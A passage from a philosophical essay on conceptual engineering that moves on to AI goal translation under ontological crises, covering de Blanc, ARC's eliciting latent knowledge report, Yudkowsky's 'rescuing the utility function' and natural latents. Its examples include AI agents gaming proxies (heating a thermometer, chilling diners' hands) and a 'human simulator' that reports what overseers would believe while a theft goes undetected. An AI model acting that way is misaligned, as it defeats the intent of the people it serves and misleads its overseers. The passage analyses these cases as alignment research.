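Belleri's own reply is to admit that the subject has changed but deny that this does any harm. She distinguishes two kinds of inquiry. In a semantically conservative inquiry, we expect an answer that uses words with their existing meanings. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs, or a biologist who asks how many fish there are in a certain lake, does not want a new definition of "fish". In a semantically progressive inquiry, we are ready from the start to change what our words mean if it will help. Belleri thinks that the astronomers who asked what a planet is at their 2006 meeting in Prague were conducting a progressive inquiry.

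If Erika asks in that spirit whether free will is compatible with determinism, she can change what she means by "free will" and still be pursuing the same inquiry. In Belleri's view, the stages belong to one inquiry because they share the aim of answering the original question, even if the subject has changed along the way.

Belleri doesn't think every change is acceptable. Someone who revises "fish" while asking whether whales are fish may no longer know what the question is, and might do better to ask whether whales breathe through gills. Someone who asks whether phlogiston is toxic should drop the question on learning that phlogiston doesn't exist. Erika, however, can keep her question, because she hasn't changed the notions of compatibility and determinism.

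This last test is too weak. By the same reasoning, Erika could use "free will" to mean the ability to whistle, find that whistling is compatible with determinism, and say that she had answered her question. Belleri says that we have to judge case by case when a question has become a different one, and concedes that neither her account nor its rivals have a clear criterion for this. She thinks the advantage of her account is that we can say both that the subject changed and that the inquiry continued, whereas on the other accounts we have to choose. That is an advantage in describing the astronomers. But to decide whether Erika's question has become a different one, we still have to ask how close her new concept is to what she wanted to understand, which is the question Jackson left us with.

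Österblom is less concerned about continuity than Belleri is. Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one so that we would replace a pocketknife with a surgical knife and not with a hammer, but he didn't require us to go on thinking about the pocketknife. Österblom considers it a gain if explication leads us from our original questions to more worthwhile ones, and cites Matti Eklund's similar remark from 2024 that "changing the topic is sometimes exactly the point".

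Österblom limits this to theoretical work. If we want the public to use "marriage" or "family" in a new way, we have to be able to talk to them in the meantime, and continuity may matter a great deal. A theorist can simply define a term and use it. Kevin Scharp, for example, proposes to replace the concept of truth because it leads to contradictions, such as the one produced by "This sentence is false". But he wants the replacement only for certain theoretical purposes, and says there is no need for flyers or public service announcements.

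A theorist who uses a new concept to deal with an old problem should still explain to the people who had the problem how the two are connected. Österblom, building on a distinction of Pinder's, describes three ways of doing this. We can use the new concept to clarify the old problem and then return to it, as Maher did with probability. We can claim that a new version of the problem is a better way of understanding the old one, and solve the new version, as mathematicians did with Zeno's paradoxes. Or we can try to show that we don't need an answer to the old problem, as Quine did with the ordered pair. The second way is the most open to Strawson's charge, because it works only if the new version really is a version of the same problem.

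Pinder's *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning* responds to Cappelen's view that if externalism is true, we have hardly any control over what our words mean, which makes conceptual engineering effectively impossible. Pinder argues that conceptual engineers should mainly be concerned with what a speaker means by a word on a given occasion, which is often easy to change. Erika can say, "By 'free will' I'm going to mean being the sole source of one's actions", and anyone who accuses her of changing the subject can then ask whether this is a good thing to mean when people have asked about free will.

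What must stay the same depends partly on who asked the question. *The Old Problem Problem* describes what it calls the New Problem Problem, the complaint that conceptual engineers answer questions nobody was asking. This complaint doesn't apply to the astronomers, because they had asked for a new classification themselves. It doesn't apply to Erika either, if the question was her own and she was ready to revise it. But she can't decide for other people that their questions may be revised. If a court has to decide whether a prisoner was tortured under a particular statute, a philosopher with a better definition of torture may have good advice for the legislature, but the court's question is about the statute as it stands.

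## Whether a translated AI goal is still the goal that was given

Someone who carries out an instruction can change the subject too. Suppose Jessica, who disagreed with Luke about whether a plate was warm, buys a robot and tells it to keep the plates warm. If the robot later starts to model the world with different concepts, it has to restate her goal in those concepts before it can act on it. We can then ask whether the restated goal is still the one she gave it.

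### How a goal loses its definition

An agent's ontology is the set of states and entities it uses to model the world. Programmers can give an agent a goal by assigning each state in its ontology a number, called a utility, that is higher for better states. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that these utilities are defined only for the states of one particular model. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, its goal may be undefined in the new model, and the agent can't make plans until the goal is defined there. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

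In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not mention them at all.

We could avoid the crisis by never letting the agent change its ontology, but then it wouldn't be very capable. We could also define the goal by the agent's sensory inputs, since it keeps the same senses when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by always trying to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because we want the agent to change its surroundings, and the signal is only a proxy for that. A robot whose goal was a high reading on the plate thermometer could achieve it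 by holding a match under the thermometer.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new states into the old ones.

1. For each state in the new ontology, find a probability distribution over the old states. A new state might correspond to one old state for certain, or to either of two with equal probability.
2. Take the old utilities of those states and average them, weighted by the probabilities. The result is the utility of the new state.

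To choose the probabilities, de Blanc builds a map in the other direction, from old states to new, and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. If we translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict an action's result, and translate the prediction back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict roughly the same sensory signals.

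De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. At first the agent thinks the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. A simple search program, started ten times from random values, found several pairs of maps that it couldn't improve by small changes. The table gives the best pair, with the utilities it yields for de Blanc's goal and for a different goal, standing in the second cell of the old corridor.

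| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent still goes to the right-hand end, which seems right. The other goal is less clear. In the old corridor of four cells, cell 2 was both next to the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, these are two different cells, 2 and 3. The method sends the agent to cell 2, but that is the wrong place if the programmers wanted it two steps from the right-hand end, perhaps because of a door there. They may never have thought about which they meant, since they had no reason to.

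De Blanc called the method ad hoc, noted that it takes too much computation for large ontologies, and hoped it would be a starting point for further work.

### Two maps for one plate

Jessica's robot began with an ontology in which a plate is either warm (utility 1) or cold (utility 0). In its new ontology, plates and people's hands have temperatures. It has a log of 200 dinners in which it marked each plate warm or cold by its old standards, and it can look up the temperatures at each dinner.

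Two maps from the new states to the old ones fit this log. Each gives the probability that a plate is warm in the old sense. The temperature map's probability is based on how hot the plate is, and the feeling map's is based on how the plate would feel to the person touching it.

| New state | Marked warm in the log | Temperature map | Feeling map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate at 50 °C, ordinary hands | 95 times out of 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
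| Plate at 20 °C, ordinary hands | 5 times out of 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plate at 20 °C, hands just out of iced water | Never occurred | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two maps match in the probability they give each entry in the log, so the log gives no evidence for one over the other, and another thousand dinners of the same kind wouldn't either. The maps differ only for the plate at 20 °C when it is touched by somebody with very cold hands, to whom it would feel warm.

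The robot now has two options. It can put the plate in the oven, which heats it to 50 °C nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves it at 20 °C. Or it can make everyone hold their hands in iced water before dinner, which always works.

- On either map, the oven is worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86.
- On the temperature map, the iced water is worth 0.05.
- On the feeling map, the iced water is worth 0.95.

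The robot uses the oven if it has adopted the temperature map and the iced water if it has adopted the feeling map.

De Blanc's way of choosing a map wouldn't necessarily help. It requires both models to predict the same signals, and if the robot learns about warmth only from what the diners say, this requirement favours the feeling map. The new model predicts that people with chilled hands will call the plate warm, and the old model predicts this only if the plate counts as warm.

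The robot would do better to stay uncertain between the maps. If it gives each a probability of one half, the iced water is worth 0.5 and the oven still wins. It would choose the iced water only if it gave the feeling map a probability above 90 per cent. This caution works because the robot has a reliable ordinary way to achieve the goal. If the oven worked only four times in ten, it would be worth 0.41, and the robot would choose the iced water once it gave the feeling map a probability above 40 per cent.

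*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a sound translation as one that ties different symbols, such as "red" and the Latin "rubrum", to the same objects. Both maps do equally well on this test of sameness of reference for the 200 dinners. To apply it to the cold-handed diner's plate, we would have to know whether that plate is one of the things Jessica calls warm, which is what we wanted to learn from the map.

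Jessica presumably wants her food kept hot, so translating "warm" into a temperature is right for plates. If she had a fever and told the robot to keep her warm, she would use the same word but care about how she felt, and a robot that pointed to the thermostat would not have done what she asked.

### Strawson's argument about goals

The argument about the robot can be put in Strawson's form, but De Blanc mentions neither Strawson nor Carnap, and the comparison with their dispute is this report's own.

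1. Jessica stated her goal with an everyday concept, and people use such concepts for many purposes.
2. The robot does what she asked only if the plates are warm in her sense.
3. The robot adopted its new concepts because they help it to predict things, which is a narrower purpose.
4. Concepts selected for prediction need not mark the distinctions that mattered to her.
5. So a robot that pursues the goal as restated in the new concepts has not thereby done what she asked. Where the two senses come apart, it may be pursuing a different goal.

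Strawson also argued that solving a philosophical puzzle requires a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. Jessica isn't puzzled about warmth, so the robot doesn't need to explain why an argument had seemed sound. She wants a warm plate, just as Carnap's bacteriologist wants a slice of tissue and doesn't mind which tool cuts it. Carnap's reply therefore works much better for goals than for philosophical puzzles. A robot that can measure temperatures will usually keep plates warm better than one that can only sort them into warm and cold.

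But the bacteriologist can look at the slice and see whether it is any good, and Jessica can feel the plate. By contrast, people often give goals to agents so that they don't have to check the results, and sometimes they can't check them.

The robot also differs from the physicist in Strawson's example, whose concept of temperature leaves out how things feel. The robot's new ontology doesn't leave this out, since it includes people's hands and could include their nerves, but nothing in it shows which combination of these things Jessica meant by "warm". In Quine's terms, the robot needs a list of what she wanted from the word, and a log of plates doesn't provide one.

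De Blanc's first condition on the map between the two models is that it should depend only on their structure, not on how anybody has labelled the states. That is sensible if the labels are arbitrary. But when a programmer labels a state "warm", the label is a clue to what the programmer had in mind. De Blanc's condition prevents the robot from using that clue, and so excludes what Strawson called extra-systematic remarks.

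### Keeping the old concepts

On Pinder's reading, Strawson's first argument applies only when someone gives up the old concept altogether. An agent can replace its ontology just as completely. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to everyday objects with shapes and colours. When a prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics, the robot crashes, because its utility function takes a list of objects as input, not particles.

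People have learned a lot of physics without their values breaking down. Dai suggests that we keep our old ontology and values and add rules for consulting physics in limited circumstances, so we never have to decide which arrangements of particles are pain, or which are ourselves. This is partial explication, though Dai doesn't use the term. For example, we still call plates warm, but use a thermometer when the exact temperature matters.

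De Blanc's agent is a mixed case. It makes all its predictions in the new ontology but evaluates new states by translating them into old ones, so the old states remain as entries in the map. De Blanc also suggests that, before turning the agent on, programmers could translate its goal into every ontology it might adopt. The agent would then never face a crisis, but the programmers would have settled the question about the iced water before anyone had thought of it.

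Keeping the old concept helps an agent less than it helped Jessica and Luke, who needed it only to state their puzzle. The robot can keep its old concept and ask whether the plate on the table is warm in the old sense, but it has never applied that sense to somebody with chilled hands. Its concept is also only a copy of Jessica's. She told somebody what she wanted, and a programmer turned this into two states called "warm" and "cold". Even if the robot preserves those states perfectly, it preserves what the programmer wrote, which may differ from what Jessica meant.

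Dai doubts that the human arrangement will work forever. We think of the world as made up of ourselves, other people and inanimate matter, and this may not be possible if, in the future, some people have vast numbers of copies of themselves or have merged into group minds. Schroeder and Preston did not think it a flaw in our concept of a person that it gives no answer when a machine copies somebody. That is reasonable for a thought experiment, but an agent with the goal of protecting a particular person would have to decide which copies to protect.

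Dai also thinks that every translation may be arbitrary, because evolution put our world models together piecemeal. That may be true in some cases. But the plate example shows that a translation can be uncertain without being arbitrary, since people have reasons for wanting plates warm, and these reasons count against the iced water.

### Asking the person who gave the goal

Jessica still has her concept, so the robot can ask her whether a cool plate counts as warm if her hands have been in iced water. Her answer to that one question would settle everything the 200 dinners left open. Quine said that we must ask a speaker which paraphrase he is prepared to accept, and his advice seems even better for an agent about to act on the paraphrase.

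Asking works only if the person can understand the cases and see what matters in them. In John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an AI shows somebody pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it. The person ranks a world low only when its pictures, which are mostly from news reports, show mass graves. The AI concludes that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

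Wentworth's explanation is that we care about things we infer, such as whether other people are happy, not the evidence we infer them from. An AI that gives us what we would approve of on the evidence may therefore not give us what we wanted. The things we care about may not even exist. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and it is hard to know what an AI should do about that if there are no ghosts. Perhaps it should drop the goal, as Belleri suggested we drop the question of whether phlogiston is toxic.

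*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives a precise version of the problem of asking an AI what it knows. In its example, an AI controls a vault that contains a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan it might carry out, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video would still look good if a thief swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI presumably worked out that this would happen in order to predict the video, so we would like to train it to tell us.

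We can train it on cases where people are sure what happened and hope it answers honestly in the others. But two quite different systems would do equally well on the training cases.

- The direct translator takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and restates it in human terms. If the AI's model records what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack".
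- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and gives that as the answer.

If nobody could detect the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Like the maps for the plate, the two fit all the past data but differ in a new case. The human simulator has an advantage because people label the training cases, and when they make a mistake, it copies the mistake and gets a better score.

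Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the direct translator, and for a counterexample to each.

- Somebody who operates the vault can try to fool other people and then label the case correctly. But the AI could learn to answer as the best-informed human would, and so miss any tampering that no human could understand.
- AI assistants could teach people what the AI has learned. But the AI may learn things in training much more cheaply than anyone could explain them.
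- People could adopt the model that predicts best. But it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they couldn't say what had happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

They also considered penalising complicated systems during training, reasoning that a translator only has to look things up, while a simulator needs a whole model of a human being. But the translation gets longer as the AI's model gets bigger, while the model of the human doesn't. Penalising systems that compute their answers slowly seemed more promising, and they could not rule out that some version would work.

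The human simulator is a problem for Strawson too, because it describes how people use words almost perfectly. Given a video, it predicts exactly what a competent speaker would say. Yet it is the wrong translator, since the owner wants the diamond to be in the vault, not just a video that would lead people to say it is. Strawson could rightly answer that our use of "diamond" includes taking back what we said when we learn about the fake, so a good description of usage would include this too. But then an AI has to predict what people would say if they knew what it knows, which requires telling them what it knows in words they understand, and that was the original problem.

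Christiano and colleagues narrowed the problem to unambiguous failures, in which the AI understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the AI knows it. They set aside borderline cases of tampering. Carnap was similarly modest about how far a philosopher must clarify an explicandum. Starting with clear cases seems sensible, but the robot's question about iced water might not be one, at least until Jessica has answered.

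Researchers have since made progress in putting an AI's internal states into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for explaining a large language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, in ordinary language. The method is unsupervised, meaning nobody has to supply correct explanations for it to learn from. ARC's question applies here too, since we need to know whether an explanation reports what the activations represent or only something a reader would find plausible.

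### Searching for the cases where the concepts part

Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one only in most cases. That is enough for a thermometer, because the exceptions are rare and do little harm, but not for an agent that searches for the best way to achieve a goal.

Suppose the robot has 1,000 possible plans, and its map agrees with Jessica's judgement on 990 of them. The map gives the other ten a rating of 1, but she would rate them at 0. The best of the 990 is rated 0.9 by both. If the robot chose a plan at random, it would choose a bad one only one time in a hundred. If it chooses the plan with the highest rating on its map, it will choose a bad one every time.

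A translated goal can match the original in 99 per cent of cases and still lead the agent wrong every time it acts. Philosophers look for odd cases because they are puzzling, but an agent that searches hard enough finds them because its mistakes look like successes there. The robot would not have found the iced water option if it had kept to what people usually do about plates.

An agent can also create the odd cases. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change the world so much that the values we gave them no longer fit. For example, until AI systems were writing a great deal, people had little reason to ask whether honesty requires us to say that an AI wrote something. On this view, training an AI on new judgements doesn't solve the problem, because people express those judgements in the old vocabulary.

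This last step seems too pessimistic. People extend their words to new cases all the time. Someone asked today whether it is dishonest to pass off a machine's essay as one's own uses the old word "dishonest" to make a new judgement. Quine's remark that we warp usage gradually applies here. But people can make such a judgement only after the case has arisen, so it helps only an agent that goes on asking.

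### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a rule for what to do with our values when science changes our view of what exists. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains the rule with the same example that Carnap and Strawson used. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and wanted the world to be warm and not merely to feel warm to them. Then scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends that people go on valuing warmth, rather than despair that the universe contains only particles with no temperature of their own. Warm water still has heat in it, and we now know what heat is made of.

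Yudkowsky presents this as advice, not as a discovery. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who came to care about moving particles, so we can't choose between them on grounds of consistency. He appeals instead to the intuitions of people who haven't made up their minds, and to how we would have felt if we had always known the truth. People who grew up knowing that heat was moving particles, for example, would simply like warm summers.

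The rule is sensible, but it depends on knowing which Y the old X consists of. Arbital says that the motion of particles matches our notion of heat fairly exactly, but we still have to choose between total and average energy. A lake at 15 °C contains far more disordered energy than a cup of tea at 90 °C because it has so many more particles, but the average particle in the tea has more. If warmth consisted of the total, the lake would be warmer than the tea, which we know is wrong because we already know how to use "warm". The average still doesn't settle what to do about Luke, to whom the same plate feels cold.

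Yudkowsky discusses a harder case, in which people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single thing. On discovering that they are different, people could decide that both kinds of heat are valuable, or their feelings about one of them might change. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that no map between two models of the world preserves every feature, so aligning them requires choosing what to preserve. Quine made that choice for the ordered pair by stating what mathematicians wanted from it, and the people in Yudkowsky's example would have to work out what they wanted from heat.

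If the old concept rested on a mistake, Yudkowsky suggests going back to whatever made people care about it. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had come to value the fluid because they liked warmth. When they learn that there is no such fluid, it would be better for them to start again from their liking for warmth than to look for whatever is most like caloric, such as electricity. The same applies to someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commands, and then stopped believing in God.

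An agent with only a utility function can't go back to the reasons behind its goal by itself. De Blanc's corridor agent has a number for each cell but no record of why anybody wanted it to stand at the right-hand end. If the numbers stop making sense, it can only look for the closest match. To recover the reasons, it has to consult the programmers, who have them.

### When a translation is guaranteed

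Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents with different concepts can be sure of translating between them. They start from a problem they credit to Quine, that two models can make the same testable predictions and still be quite different inside. In practice concepts seem to match rather well, but Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests it has already picked out most of the things a word might mean. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations.

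They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each uses a hidden quantity, or latent, to explain what the two parts have in common, and Bob's latent may be nothing like Alice's. Alice's latent is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once we know the latent, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from either part alone.

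Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. We can measure the temperature in either of two chunks of the gas that are some way apart. Once we know it, the positions and speeds of the particles in one chunk give us no further information about those in the other.

They prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers. Mediation means that everything the two parts have in common has to pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be found in either part, so the parts have it in common, and Bob's latent must contain it.

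They also prove the converse. If Alice's latent satisfies mediation but isn't natural, there is some Bob to whom it can't be translated. Bob may use the whole of the first part as his latent, because once we know it, we can learn nothing more from it about the second. He may also use the whole of the second part. So if Alice's latent can be worked out from whatever Bob uses, it can be worked out from either part alone, which means it satisfies redundancy.

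The result still holds approximately if the two conditions hold approximately. In one of their examples, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two answers nearly always agree, unless the coin is almost fair. So if we know the coin's bias, our average uncertainty about Carol's answer is at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

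Temperature therefore survives a change of ontology. An agent that predicts the behaviour of gases as well as we do, and whose concepts explain what the two chunks have in common, must have something from which we could work out the temperature. This gives Carnap's preference for such concepts a justification he didn't have. It also partly answers the fourth premise of the argument about goals, because concepts selected for prediction will tend to include natural latents.

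The guarantee is less secure for the feeling of warmth. If the parts of the world are how the plate feels to Jessica and how it feels to Luke, "feels warm to Luke" doesn't meet the redundancy condition, because we can't work out how it feels to him from how it feels to her. It may well meet the condition if we choose different parts, such as what Luke says now and what he says a minute later. So the guarantee depends on choosing the right parts of the world for the word we want to translate. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts. Finding this out means describing how people use words, which Strawson said a model-builder couldn't avoid.

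Natural latents don't always exist. When they do, the theorem applies only where Alice and Bob make the same predictions. They needn't agree about everything, but a robot adopts a new ontology because it predicts some things better than the old one did, and people may disagree with the robot about those things. For example, someone who has never tried it may expect a cool plate to feel cold even after she has had her hands in iced water, while the robot correctly predicts that it will feel warm.

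It is also not enough for the predictions to be close by the usual measure. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes someone sending a million-bit message down a line. Alice is almost certain that the message will arrive intact, while Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and will output only noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in a quadrillion. Only about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, as much as we get when a coin that might be double-headed lands heads fifty times in a row. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends of the line have nothing in common. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the usual measure of closeness may be the wrong one. They also proved a weaker guarantee for latents constructed in a particular way, but it becomes less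 useful as the number of observed variables grows.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) leads to a similar conclusion through a different argument. Kirchner's *elementary condensation* (2026) summarises it as the claim that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on what the concepts in it are. Demski's *condensation and relevance* (2026) says the theory assumes that the agents agree about a few objective observations, such as instrument readings, and tries to show that, under some further assumptions, they will then share many abstract concepts. If the shared observations are instrument readings, the shared concepts would unsurprisingly include temperature. Whether they would include everything Jessica means by "warm" depends on whether what people say about their plates also counts as an observation.

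### Choosing a goal from the agent's own concepts

Knowing which of an AI's concepts matches ours doesn't give the AI our goal. A thief can know what the owner means by "safe" without wanting to keep the owner's property safe. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) makes this point about AI systems meant to learn human values, which have to connect their own goals to the concept as well as track what people mean by it.

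Wentworth's current plan would avoid having to write down a human goal and translate it into whatever ontology the AI develops. According to *The Plan* (2025), researchers should first learn to interpret an AI's internal concepts reliably, then look through them for a good target, and aim the AI's search for plans at it.

This would be an open change of subject, like the astronomers' vote on "planet". Since the goal is hers, Jessica can look through the robot's concepts and decide that "plate above 45 °C" will do. Nobody has misunderstood her, even if that isn't quite what she meant by "warm". But before she can accept the robot's concept, she has to know what it covers, including cases she hasn't thought of, and compare that with what she wanted. Anyone who chooses for her also has to know what she wanted.
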